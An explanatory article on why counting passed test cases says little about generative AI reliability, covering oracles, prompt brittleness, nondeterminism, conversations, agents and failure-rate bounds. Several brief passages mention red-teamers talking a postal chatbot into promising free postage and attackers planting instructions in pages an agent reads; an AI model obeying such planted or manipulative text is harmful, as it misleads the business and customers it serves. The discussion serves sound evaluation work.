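# Testing generative AI: why counting test cases fails, and whether models can test other models

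## What does passing ten thousand test cases show about ordinary software?

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. It developed for programs that follow fixed rules, where the same input leads to the same output and a programmer can trace a wrong output to a line of code. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code in response to a request, work differently, but the people who test them still use much of the older vocabulary and still count test cases. Teams often release a program after it passes ten thousand tests. For ordinary software that can be a sound decision, but mostly for reasons other than the number of tests.

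### A postage calculator

A small function that calculates postage can serve as an example. The user enters a weight in whole grams, up to seven digits long, and chooses inland or abroad delivery. Inland post costs €1 up to 100 g, €2 up to 500 g and €4 up to 2,000 g. Post abroad costs twice as much in each band. The function rejects a weight of zero and anything above 2,000 g. Its input space, the set of all inputs it can receive, contains twenty million combinations, with ten million weights for each destination.

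A test case is one input together with a rule that decides whether the response is acceptable. For the input "250 g, inland", the rule is that the answer must be €2. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2021), from ISTQB, the international board that certifies software testers, defines a "low-level" test case as one with concrete values for the input, the expected result, and the conditions before and after the run. A test suite is a collection of test cases that a team runs together. The oracle is whatever decides whether a response is right or wrong, in this case the printed price list. When a programmer later changes the function, perhaps to add a new band, the team reruns the old cases to see whether the change broke something that used to work. Testers call cases used this way regression tests.

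Nobody writes twenty million test cases for a postage calculator. The tester divides the inputs into classes that the code should treat alike, known in the textbooks as equivalence partitions, and tests a few members of each. For inland post the classes look like this:

| Weights | Correct response | Boundary values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g | refusal | 0 |
| 1 to 100 g | €1 | 1 and 100 |
| 101 to 500 g | €2 | 101 and 500 |
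| 501 to 2,000 g | €4 | 501 and 2,000 |
| 2,001 to 9,999,999 g | refusal | 2,001 and 9,999,999 |

The edges of the classes deserve most of the attention because programmers tend to make mistakes there (Hamburg and Roman, 2025, *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB Foundation Level Syllabus*). Suppose the code should check for "weight ≤ 100" but the programmer types "weight < 100". The function then overcharges for exactly one weight in the lowest band, so a test at 50 g passes but a test at 100 g fails.

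The table gives nine boundary values. A more rigorous variant of the technique also tests the neighbours on both sides of each boundary value, which brings the total to 17 weights. Hamburg and Roman show how the extra tests help, using a login field that must reject names shorter than six characters. They write the length check in ten wrong ways, each with the wrong comparison sign. Tests at five and six characters expose eight of the ten. The other two are "length = 5" instead of "length ≤ 5" and "length ≠ 6" instead of "length < 6". Both give correct answers at five and six characters, so only the tests at four and seven reveal them.

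Adding one weight from the middle of each of the four larger classes brings the postage suite to 21 weights. Running each weight for both destinations makes 42 test cases, about two for every million possible inputs.

Testers decide whether such a suite is thorough by measuring its coverage. They identify the items worth exercising and calculate what proportion of them the suite exercised. The items can be boundary values, in which case the 42 cases reach 100%. They can also be parts of the code, such as lines or branches, which count as covered if they ran at least once during testing.

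All of this assumes that inputs in one class succeed or fail together. According to ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, a study text from the American testing board, the theory behind the technique is that if a test with one value from a class detects a defect, tests with the other values in that class should detect it too. If that holds, 42 results represent those for twenty million inputs.

The assumption does not always hold. Suppose the programmer, while trying something out, added a line that sets the price to zero for a weight of exactly 250 g, and forgot to delete it. All 42 tests pass because none of them uses 250 g. A code coverage report would show that no test had run that line, but it would not reveal missing code. If the price list includes a discount for books and the programmer never wrote the code for it, the tests can run every line while the discount is still missing. Testers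 therefore look at both the specification and the code when they draw up their classes. In a function this small, they can check the assumption by reading the code. It compares the weight with 100, 500 and 2,000, and if it contains nothing else that could treat 250 g differently from 251 g, the assumption is safe.

Even tests at the correct boundary can miss a bug. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% on each trade with a minimum of €1, so the rule changes at €100. At €100.00 and €100.01, both rules give a fee of €1.00 after rounding, so tests at those amounts pass whichever rule the code applies. Hamburg and Roman therefore test €99.49 and €100.50, the nearest amounts at which the wrong rule produces a wrong fee.

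### The presence of bugs and their absence

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In the original, this conclusion follows from a calculation, although people often repeat it as general pessimism.

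Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. It could perform 2 to the power of 54, or roughly 18 quadrillion, different multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so users needed all of them to be right. Ten thousand tests would have covered less than one multiplication in a trillion and might have missed whole classes of critical cases.

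Dijkstra concluded from this that no feasible number of tests can show that a mechanism is correct if the tester treats it as a black box, looking only at what goes in and what comes out. The way forward is to take its internal structure into account. He added that large programs make the problem worse. If each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

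The remark is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested completely, and that such a test does prove correctness. The postage calculator is such a function, and a computer could run all twenty million inputs in a short time. But the tester would need twenty million correct prices to compare the results with, and the only practical way to get them is to write a second postage calculator.

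### Programs without an oracle

That difficulty is called the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. Researchers have had considerable success generating test inputs automatically, but an input is of limited use without a way to judge whether the software's response is correct.

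Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if someone could in theory work out the correct output but the effort would be too great in practice. Many scientific programs fit this definition. An engineer writes a program to compute the stresses in a new bridge, for example, because nobody knows the answer. Other programs produce so much output that no one can check it all. One remedy is the pseudo-oracle, a second program that another team writes independently to the same specification. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they may also agree because both contain the same mistake.

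Partial oracles are often easier to find than complete ones. A tester without a price list still knows that, among accepted weights, a heavier parcel should never cost less than a lighter one to the same destination. Checking such relationships between outputs is called metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require knowing the correct output for each input. This check is weak, because a calculator that doubled every price would pass it.

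Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. In 317, it comes from a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, as many regression tests do. In 76, the oracle is implicit, because a crash is a failure whatever the program was supposed to do. The remaining 56 concern what to do when no automatic oracle is available. The last resort is then a person, who may know informal, unwritten expectations but whose time is expensive.

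An oracle can itself be wrong, either by accepting an incorrect output or by rejecting a correct one. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, calls these errors a "miss" and a "false alarm" in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, and regards oracles as useful aids that sometimes point to the wrong decision. Barr and colleagues express the same distinction formally by comparing an oracle with an ideal one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, which rules out misses, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which rules out false alarms. They note that an oracle generally cannot be both. A passed suite is therefore only as reliable as its oracle, which for the postage calculator depends on someone having copied the price list correctly.

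### Where ten thousand comes from

Ten thousand is a rough order of magnitude, not a number set by any standard. A product of moderate size could have that many test cases. The postage calculator needs 42, so a program with 250 functions of that kind needs 10,500 before anyone tests how the functions work together. Teams also tend to add a regression test for each bug they fix, so the total grows as the product ages.

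The number of test cases passed means little unless we know how the cases were chosen. A tester could reach ten thousand in a minute with a loop that tries different weights above 2,000 g, all of which the calculator should refuse. Those cases belong to a single class, so together they provide much weaker evidence than the original 42. If the team had picked its cases at random from real use, it could also make a statistical claim about how often the program fails, which hand-picked cases do not support.

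Passing a well-designed suite of ten thousand test cases shows that the program gave acceptable responses to those inputs. Testers can infer that it will also respond acceptably to the rest if the input classes match the way the code works, and that it will keep doing so if it behaves the same way each time it runs. With ordinary software, they usually have good grounds for believing that both conditions hold, because they can inspect the code.

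Researchers test AI models on question sets of similar size. One of the most popular, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as philosophy, medicine and law, according to *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024). OpenAI's o1 model scored 92.3% on MMLU in 2024, which was a strong result at the time but meant more than 1,200 wrong answers. A payroll program that failed 1,200 tests would go back to its programmers. A perfect score on such a question set is not always possible, because some of the stored answers are wrong, as Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research told Pillay.

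In ordinary software, a single failure points to a defect that someone can find and repair. For systems that learn from data, however, Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one failed case does not show that the system is defective, and that one error in 10,000 cases may be quite satisfactory.

### How a language model produces its output

Chat assistants run on large language models, which process text as tokens, typically words or parts of words. The text a user submits is the prompt. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) describes prompts as taking the place of inputs in a test. The model converts the prompt into numbers and computes the probability that each available token comes next. The system adds one token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply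 is complete.

The simplest way to choose the next token, which Aleti describes, is to take the most probable one each time. Chat products commonly sample instead, drawing the token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Suppose someone asks a model for the price of a 250 g inland letter, and when it reaches the price, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "two", which is correct, and 0.1 to "four". Under plain sampling, about one reply in ten will contain the wrong price, even though the prompt is the same every time.

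People use "test" for several activities with these models. A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, trace the idea to the older machine-learning practice of training a model on one part of a dataset and evaluating it on a part held back. Once researchers all used the same split of the same data, as with the ImageNet collection of pictures, they could compare their models directly. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, for example by getting it to produce harmful material or to bypass its safety measures. Pillay reports that by the end of 2024 virtually all the major AI companies red-teamed their models before release.

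Testing a finished product has another purpose. Suppose a postal company wants to put a chat assistant on its website. A benchmark score might help it choose a model, and red-teamers might try to talk the assistant into promising free postage. The company also has to find out whether the whole product, including its instructions to the model and the price database the assistant consults, answers ordinary customers acceptably. It can check quoted prices against the database, but not whether an explanation was clear or suited the customer's situation. Aleti observes that human evaluators may disagree on such questions.

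## Why does the same count say so little about a generative model?

A language model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, often has around 100,000 entries. A prompt of 20 tokens is roughly fifteen English words, the length of a short customer question. Any token can stand in any of the 20 positions, so the number of possible prompts of that length is

100,000^20 = (10^5)^20 = 10^100,

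a one followed by a hundred zeros. Dijkstra's multiplication circuit had fewer than 10^17 possible inputs. Ten thousand test cases would cover one of these prompts in every 10^96. Most of the strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10^50 made sense, 10^50 sensible prompts would remain, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

A finite set of tests can be informative even when the input space is very large, if the code treats whole classes of inputs alike. The 42 cases for the postage calculator relied on such classes, since they left nearly all of its twenty million inputs untried. Developers also rely on them to test a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, which accepts an unlimited number of programs. A compiler follows a grammar, and a particular part of its code handles each construct, such as a loop or an addition. A developer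 who tests one loop learns something about other loops because the same lines translate them all. Compilers sometimes fail on unusual combinations of constructs, but a developer can find the faulty lines and work out which other programs they affect.

Testers have no comparable classes for language models, because every prompt passes through the same billions of numerical parameters and nobody can tell from these which prompts will succeed or fail together. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for testing prompts, notes that prompts lack the notion of coverage that programs have. Researchers have proposed substitute coverage measures for neural networks, such as the proportion of artificial neurons that a test set activates. According to Wiesbrock, such measures can point to systematic errors but do not address whether the system's results are valid.

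Without reliable classes of inputs, a model that passes on one input may still fail on similar ones. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) gives an example from a test of how well models understand running code. GPT-5.2 answered 99.12% of the original items correctly, the best result of any model, but it scored −19.52 on the paper's measure of change after the researchers altered the items. A tester could not have predicted that drop from the original result.

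### Wording and format

Customers mistype, leave words out and ask the same question in different ways. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes to the questions in eight established benchmarks and compared the scores before and after. The changes included adding typos and extra spaces, padding prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserting personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrasing. They were meant to preserve the correct answer and the information needed to find it. In checks on samples of the edited questions, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information.

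On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Padding lowered these two models' scores by less than two points each, but it lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, by 21.6 points. Paraphrasing left Claude Opus 4.5's score almost unchanged and lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with other settings. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

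Romanou and colleagues also measured how far a correct answer carries over to other versions of the same question. They recorded each response as 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose two models each answer half of all test inputs correctly. The first gets half the questions right in every version and never gets the others right. All its variance lies between questions, so one pass predicts how it will respond to the other versions. One pass predicts very little for the second model, which gets every question right in half its versions, because all its variance lies within questions. In the experiment, within-question variance made up roughly half the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares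 are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate that effect from chance.

Earlier studies reported even larger effects. Sclar and colleagues found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often rejected correct responses that used a synonym or different phrasing. They concluded that modern models handle different templates better than researchers had believed. The small effect of paraphrases on Claude Opus 4.5 fits that conclusion. But Hua and Tang's team varied templates, not spelling, so their results do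 not explain the losses from typos.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably solve the problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy on clean prompts with and without its Thinking mode, but typing errors reduced its accuracy more in Thinking mode, where the average loss was 14.7 percentage points. That test used only 100 items. Romanou and colleagues, however, found that written-out reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

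The grading errors that Hua and colleagues found also show why open-ended responses are hard to test. A 250 g inland letter has one correct price, but a customer who asks how to send a vase abroad could receive more good answers than a test case can list. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, add that developers often deliberately leave the purpose of these systems open, which makes it hard to define what a test should measure. The rule in each test case has to accept good answers that nobody foresaw. A person or another model usually has to apply the rule, so ten thousand passes may include bad answers that the grader accepted.

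### The same prompt, run again

The temperature setting controls how often a system picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable one, so a repeated prompt should produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, given repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

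Part of the cause is the hardware. Processors round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on how many requests the machine is handling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the resulting shifts in token probabilities were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a shift changes one token, the rest of the reply can change too.

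A model's answer can change between runs without getting worse. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements in three separate runs. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but for ten requirements the number of valid test cases changed between runs. An average over many items can be stable while individual results vary, so a team that wants to know whether a particular prompt is safe needs to run it more than once.

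The model that quoted the wrong price for a letter in one reply out of ten had an elicitation probability of 0.1 for that answer. The term means the probability that one fixed input produces a given behaviour. A single test of this prompt passes nine times out of ten. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. Pass@k asks whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k asks whether all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

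pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed is 59%. Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep the one that works, but not a customer who asks for a price once and gets a single answer.

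The variation is also large for agents, which are systems that let a model work through a task by using tools such as a web browser or a file editor and reading the results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agent configurations each attempt 108 tasks from a benchmark of professional work, five times per task. They sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail, and excluded runs that failed for technical reasons such as a dead server. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks received scores in more than one of these categories across the repeated attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three possible reasons for such changes: chance in the model or its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent adopts. More precise instructions may reduce the ambiguity,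 but they leave the other two sources of variation.

### Conversations

In a conversation, each reply from the model becomes part of its next input. A tester can write the customer's opening message in advance, but the later inputs depend on what the model says.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this matters. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and divided each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long the boy will need to get ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over the following turns. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the user. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction,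 in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces together in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so dividing the instruction did not itself cause the fall. To find out what had changed, Laban and Hayashi compared good and bad runs of the same instruction. They defined a model's aptitude as its score at the 90th percentile, close to its best, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but the best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a complete solution too early and then hold on to it.

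Lowering the temperature to 0 helped much less in conversations than with single prompts. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received complete instructions in one prompt, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations where the simulated user's temperature was unchanged.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same design to test five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In about a third of the instruction-model pairings (977 of 2,989), the model succeeded with the full instruction but failed in the conversation, or its score fell by at least ten points. The researchers then selected 237 of these conversations and replayed the user's messages, each time replacing one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In 63.7% of the conversations, at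 least one such replacement improved the final result, so the model's own replies had been part of the problem.

Both experiments used simulated users, who reveal information more mechanically than people do. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) instead used questions that real patients asked, including their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Part of the decline could be because follow-up questions are harder, not because the conversation is longer. A test suite with only first questions would not have shown the decline, whatever its cause.

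### Agents and their surroundings

An agent's input also includes web pages, documents and tool results, many of them written by people outside the product. Some may be out of date, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested milder faults. It altered one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the available tools. Each alteration left something out, added something irrelevant or put in something false, which gave 12 kinds in all. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, first in their original form and then with every kind of alteration. A separate model checked that the altered tasks could still be solved.

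All ten models did worse on both benchmarks with the alterations. The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents, which contains work from banking, consulting and law, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of realistic software. Scores on the original tasks predicted the size of the loss poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but with the alterations Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 36.4.

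False tool descriptions did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. A missing tool causes an error that the agent can detect, whereas a tool with a false description still runs. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed the altered one. The agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on unchecked.

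Results also depend on what developers call the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, decides how much of the earlier work it can see, and carries out its tool calls. Suppose the postal company tries the same model in two harnesses, one that passes it the whole conversation at every turn and one that passes only the last few messages. If a customer mentions the weight early on and asks for the price much later, the model can still see the weight in the first harness but not in the second.

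The two versions could get very different scores on the same tests, and each score would depend on more than the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* therefore treats the model's policy, the harness and the environment setup as one fixed configuration. If a team at the postal company changes the harness, or even the instructions to the model, it has a different system to test. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations covered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% covered broader contextual factors.

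### When the model changes

Updates raise the same difficulty. When a programmer adds a price band to the postage calculator, the team can see which lines changed and rerun the old tests. A new version of a language model may differ in all its parameters, and the customer usually cannot inspect them. In a small example from Sharma and colleagues, a prompt asks only for a word's part-of-speech tag. gpt-oss usually returned just the tag, but GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of it. A person would barely notice, but a program expecting only the tag could stop working.

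Xu and colleagues did not set out to study updates, but their ten models included two pairs from the same families. These are the scores on the original tasks:

| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 24.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 24.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 16.0 |

The newer Kimi model did worse on the professional tasks and better with the software tools, while the newer GLM model did the reverse. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, an eight-point difference is two tasks and could be chance. The 28-point fall between the Kimi models is harder to dismiss, especially since Kimi-K3 ranked among the three most capable models in the study on a general index. A company that had tested its product with the older model could not assume that its results still held for the newer one.

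### Bach's comparison with a platform

In *Seriously Testing LLMs* (2025), James Bach, who teaches software testing, argues from difficulties like these that testing a generative AI product is like testing a platform. A platform, such as an operating system, runs applications that its makers never saw. Likewise, when someone writes a new prompt for a model, testers have at best tried something related.

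A conventional application can shut off the parts of its platform that it doesn't need. Bach thinks a prompt can't fully do this, because instructions influence a model without controlling it. He compares testing a model to testing cybersecurity, where testers never know whether they have tried everything they should, since "there is no reliable map" of the possible bugs. He thinks even a successful fix creates an unlimited amount of regression testing.

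Bach recommends running the same process many times and examining the differences. In one of his experiments, he asks a model at least ten times to list every item of one kind in a text, such as people's names. He then asks repeatedly whether each listed item really appears there. A consistent model would produce identical lists and confirm every item each time. Like metamorphic testing, this needs no list of correct answers, but it takes many calls to the model. Checking the noun phrases in one press release, with one model, one temperature and one type of prompt, took 1,420 calls. Bach wanted to run 500 variations and estimated that they would take his computer about a year. He left the results for a later post, so his essay rests on his experience as a tester, but the experiments on wording, conversations and agents support much of it.

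### Narrow products

Bach's argument applies most strongly to a product that will attempt anything a user asks. Many companies need something much more limited. The postal company could have ordinary code ask the customer for a destination, use a model only to extract the weight from the customer's message, and pass both values to the postage calculator. The calculator would still need its 42 test cases. The code could reject any model output that was not a whole number of grams, but this check would not catch every mistake. If a customer writes "a quarter of a kilo" and the model returns 25 g, the calculator will quote the wrong price. But no customer could get this product to offer free postage, because the model never writes the reply.

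Limits like these make part of the old method usable again. Sharma and colleagues built PromptPex for prompts that work inside a larger program, where the surrounding code can filter the inputs and check the outputs. Their tool uses a language model to extract a description of valid inputs and a list of output rules from a prompt. For the part-of-speech prompt, the input must be a sentence and a word from it, and one rule is that the output must be only the tag. PromptPex then writes tests for each rule. It also reverses the rules, for example to "give the tag together with its name", and writes inputs that might lead a model to break the original rule. Another model judges whether each output follows the prompt.

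Sharma and colleagues tried this on 22 prompts and four models. For every model, the PromptPex tests exposed more rule-breaking outputs than tests from a model that had only been told to write good ones, and tests based on reversed rules exposed the most. On average, 89% of the extracted rules actually came from the prompt. Each test belongs to a rule, so developers can also see which requirements they have tested, which restores a modest form of coverage.

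The method checks compliance rather than correctness, so a model that labels a noun as a verb still passes if it returns only the tag. It excludes prompts for multi-turn conversations, and the researchers ran each test only once per model. Because the rules describe the output, they cannot guarantee that inputs covered by the same rule will succeed or fail together.

Engineers who build automated vehicles and trains narrow the problem in another way, by specifying the conditions in which the system is meant to work (its operational design domain). Wiesbrock uses obstacle detection for trains as an example. His model of the domain lists features such as weather, track, signals and road crossings, and divides the possible situations into classes. These classes resemble the partitions in the postage example, except that each also has a probability. A team can then draw test cases in the proportions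 it expects in service, which are called the operational profile.

Wiesbrock shows why the proportions of test cases matter with the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures can expect an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers can expect 86%. Both used 1,000 test cases and graded them all correctly. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the system would be right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for dogs and cats to match that ratio.

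## How many tests would it take to bound the failure rate?

A team whose tests match the proportions of the operational profile can estimate its system's failure rate, the probability that a use drawn from that profile ends in an unacceptable response. If every test passes, the estimate is zero. Hardly anyone would believe that a language model never fails, so the team also needs to calculate the highest failure rate consistent with its results.

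### The rule of three

Suppose the postal company draws 10,000 messages at random from those its customers send, runs each one through the chat assistant once, and finds every reply acceptable. If the assistant fails with probability p each time, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Statisticians often take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

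(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives n × p ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 10,000 passes, the full formula gives 0.0002995 and the shortcut gives 0.0003, or 3 failures in 10,000 uses.

The 95% confidence attached to this bound describes the test, not the assistant. If the true rate were above 3 in 10,000, a suite like this one would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower. But a product with a billion uses a day could produce 300,000 failures daily and still have a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Tighter bounds need longer clean runs:

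| Upper bound on the failure rate | Passes needed, with no failure | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 3 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

By the same arithmetic, a suite can easily miss a particular problem. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 10,000 tests all pass is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. The bound can still be calculated when some tests fail, but it is looser. With one failure in 10,000 tests, the bound is about 4.7 in 10,000, and with two it is about 6.3.

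Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to ask how long a system will probably keep working. They start from a special kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate and update it with the test results. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability that the system survives a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. If we count uses instead of hours, the postal assistant, after passing 10,000 tests, has roughly even odds of handling the next 10,000 messages without a failure. A product with a billion uses a day reaches 10,000 uses in less than a second.

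### What the bound takes for granted

These figures hold only if the company draws its test messages independently from the operational profile. A sample from January will contain few of the questions that customers ask before Christmas. Before launch there are no customer messages, so the team has to invent some, and the bound then holds only if customers write like the test team. Even an accurate profile describes only one group of users. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of an operating system varies greatly between sites, and that nobody could use tests from one environment to predict reliability in another.

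The bound also holds only if the oracle grades the replies correctly. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the true bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

Finally, the system must not change. When the team finds a failure and rewrites the assistant's instructions, it can't just keep the earlier passes and add one more for the repaired case, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time without seeing a failure from the fix.

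### A hundred variants of a hundred questions

Teams often reach 10,000 test cases by filling in templates. One template might ask for the price of sending a parcel, with 100 combinations of weight, destination and wording. 100 such templates produce 10,000 test cases, but the cases are not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands the question in one variant will probably misunderstand it in other variants of the same template.

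Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it by calculating an effective sample size. Let m be the number of variants per template and ρ the correlation between results from the same template. The suite is then worth

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. If ρ is 0, every variant counts in full. If ρ is 1, the variants of a template always pass or fail together, and each template counts once. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so 10,000 test cases are worth about 198. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

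Adding variants hardly helps. With 1,000 variants for each of the 100 templates, the suite grows to 100,000 test cases but still provides only about as much information as 200 independent ones. The team would do better to write more templates.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for frequent failures. For most open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested, about half the variance was between questions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Rare failures may cluster more or less than that. The team can't estimate the correlation from a suite in which every test passes, because there is no variation to measure, so it has to use a value from an earlier version or a similar product. The formula is also only a rough guide when there are no failures, because it comes from the variance of an average.

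### Why red-teaming gives no failure rate

Suppose a red team tries 500 ways of talking the postal assistant into free postage, and 50 work. The 10% success rate depends on the red-teamers' skill and persistence, and ordinary customers may almost never write such messages. Even if all 500 attempts had failed, a better attacker might succeed on the next try, and the rule of three would not apply because the attempts are not random draws from the operational profile.

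A red team's discovery can help estimate the failure rate if the company knows how often customers send that input. Suppose one phrasing has a 0.2 probability of eliciting a promise of free postage and appears in one of every 100,000 logged messages. It adds 0.2 × 1/100,000, or 2 in a million, to the failure rate. This is a lower bound on the total, since other phrasings may work too. The figure goes out of date as soon as someone posts the trick online and more customers try it.

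### Aircraft, reactors and a billion hours

Engineers who build aircraft control systems encountered these numbers decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that meeting this requirement would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Each aircraft also has several such systems.

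In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used the same formula for n passes in a row to calculate how much testing this kind of reliability would require. Their example was a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per ten billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

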